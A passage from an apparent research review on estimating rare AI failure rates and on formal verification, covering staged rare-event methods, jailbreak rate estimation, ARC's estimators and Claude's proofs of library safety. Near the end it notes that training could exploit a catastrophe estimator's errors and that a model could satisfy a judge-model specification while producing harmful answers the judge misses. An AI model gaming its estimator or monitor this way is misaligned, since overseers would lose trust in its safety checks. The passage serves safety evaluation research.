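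Parulekar and Liu propose a method that approaches a rare event in stages. It starts with a population of activations and keeps those that come closest to producing the target token. It then copies the survivors with slight variations and repeats this with a stricter threshold. If half survive each stage, a one-in-a-billion event takes about 30 stages. To save trials this way, the method relies on a fitted formula for which activations are plausible. When the formula gave too little weight to extreme activations, the method badly underestimated some probabilities, most visibly with the hexadecimal inputs.

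The staged method did better when the penalties for overestimates and underestimates were similar, apart from a near tie on the two-layer model. QLD did better when the penalty for underestimates was much larger, because it tended to overestimate. A certifier would prefer overestimates to underestimates, but QLD's tendency to overestimate on three small models does not guarantee an upper bound.

Other recent work studies more realistic failures. *SCARCE* (2026) applies a staged method to jailbreaks, using the internal states of a safety classifier with eight billion parameters, and adds bounds that account for choosing the thresholds during the run. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) trains a model towards the unwanted behaviour, using a smooth substitute for the yes/no score. Unlike the method of Angell and colleagues, it doesn't need initial examples of failure.

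ARC has turned to simpler networks. Since 2025 it has aimed to understand a network's outputs better than random sampling can, as its *Competing with sampling* explains. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* makes its estimates by passing an approximate probability distribution through the network, without running it on any input. These estimates beat sampling by a wide margin on wide networks with random weights. But *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) says that the method has good guarantees only for untrained networks. Training creates the structure that matters for safety, and that structure is hard to analyse even in tiny models. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody has yet explained.

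ARC eventually wants to train models until their estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably low. The estimator would then have to stay accurate even when models are trained to lower its estimate, since training could exploit the estimator's errors instead of making the models safer.

### Proving most inputs safe and sampling the rest

A proof can cover inputs that no test will reach. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines proof with sampling for ordinary programs. Its example is a safety monitor. An automated solver, which checks whether any input can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, proves that no input below 50 can make the monitor fail. Larger inputs, which make up 0.57% of traffic, lead to a calculation too complicated to analyse, so the tester samples only from those. Each of these runs is about 176 times as informative as a run on ordinary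 traffic.

In general, let $w$ be the probability that an input falls in the unproved region, and let $p_R$ be the failure rate within that region. The overall failure rate is $w\,p_R$, so it is below $p$ if $p_R$ is below $p/w$. By the zero-failure rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes about

$$n\ \approx\ \frac{3w}{p}$$

clean trials drawn from the unproved region. The table shows what this means for the aviation-style target of one failure in a billion.

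| Probability of the unproved region | Clean trials needed | Time at one trial a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing proved) | 3 billion | 95 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in a million | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a billion | none | none |

For the four-nines target, proving that the system is safe on all but a thousandth of the inputs would reduce the number of trials to 29, as importance sampling did. The proof shows that the system doesn't fail on the other inputs, which the tester had to assume with importance sampling.

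Ray and Thakkar's tool, DiSE, repeatedly chooses between sampling a region and trying to prove something about it, depending on which is likely to reduce the uncertainty more for the effort required. One experiment tested whether a rare event's rate was above or below a limit. DiSE needed about 520 runs however close the rate was to the limit, while ordinary sampling was still inconclusive after 200,000 runs when the gap was 0.05 percentage points or less.

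The results on a larger collection were more mixed. On 126 small programs from a software-verification competition, DiSE found the exact failure rate for 59, compared with 51 for a method that relied on proof alone. But ordinary sampling gave a narrower interval on 62 of the 126, and its median interval was about a sixth as wide as DiSE's. Ray and Thakkar left out 158 of the original 601 programs because the tool couldn't handle features such as pointers and decimal numbers, and another 147 because they ran past the time limit. They calculated the reduction from 3 billion trials to 3 million but did not test it on a real aviation program.

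The calculation also assumes that the tester knows the input distribution exactly. The unproved region might have a probability of one in 1,000 in testing but one in 100 in deployment. If the failure rate inside the region stays the same, the certified bound rises from one failure in a billion inputs to one in 100 million. The failure rate inside the region could change too. In the proved region, the program cannot fail under any distribution of inputs, which is a stronger guarantee than any of the bounds on distribution shift offered.

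### What has a specification

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, showed that Claude could prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which tests software by running it on many unusual inputs. Such proofs had been too expensive for almost everyone, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

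According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project used software to convert each existing test into a formal specification, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the program crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the proofs cover 239 such test programs and also rule out memory errors and failed assertions (checks that programmers write into their code). The proofs cover every possible input up to that size, of which there are more than $10^{150{,}000{,}000}$. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the earlier tests had missed.

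These proofs were possible because "the program does not crash" means the same thing for every library. Stronger claims need a specification of what the particular program should do. Claude also proved that a zlib implementation in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for that compression format, but most software has no such document. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns bugs that break a program's unwritten rules. These bugs are harder to find because they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

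A correct proof can also mislead if the specification is wrong, which a proof checker can't detect, or if the real machine differs from the one in the proof. Anthropic's proofs describe programs running in a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, so a version compiled for a different processor needs its own proof. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification and assumptions. Both work for a verification company, which has an interest in that conclusion, but we think it is correct. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is also optimistic about the technology but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

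For a language model, we would have to prove something like "no input leads to a harmful answer", but nobody has written a specification of "harmful answer". Whether an answer is harmful can depend on who is asking, what they already know and what they do next, none of which appears in the text. The Alignment Research Center's plan requires a detector that has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe and that a useful model would almost never trigger. The center says it doesn't know how to build one.

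ARC suggests formalizing vague properties by defining them in terms of another model's verdict. "The model writes buggy code" could mean that a second model, when asked whether the code has bugs, answers yes. Likewise, an answer would count as harmful if a particular judge model flagged it. This definition is precise enough, in principle, to prove something about, but the proof would only show that the judge never flags the model's answers. If the judge misses one harmful answer in five, a model could satisfy the specification and still give the ones it misses.
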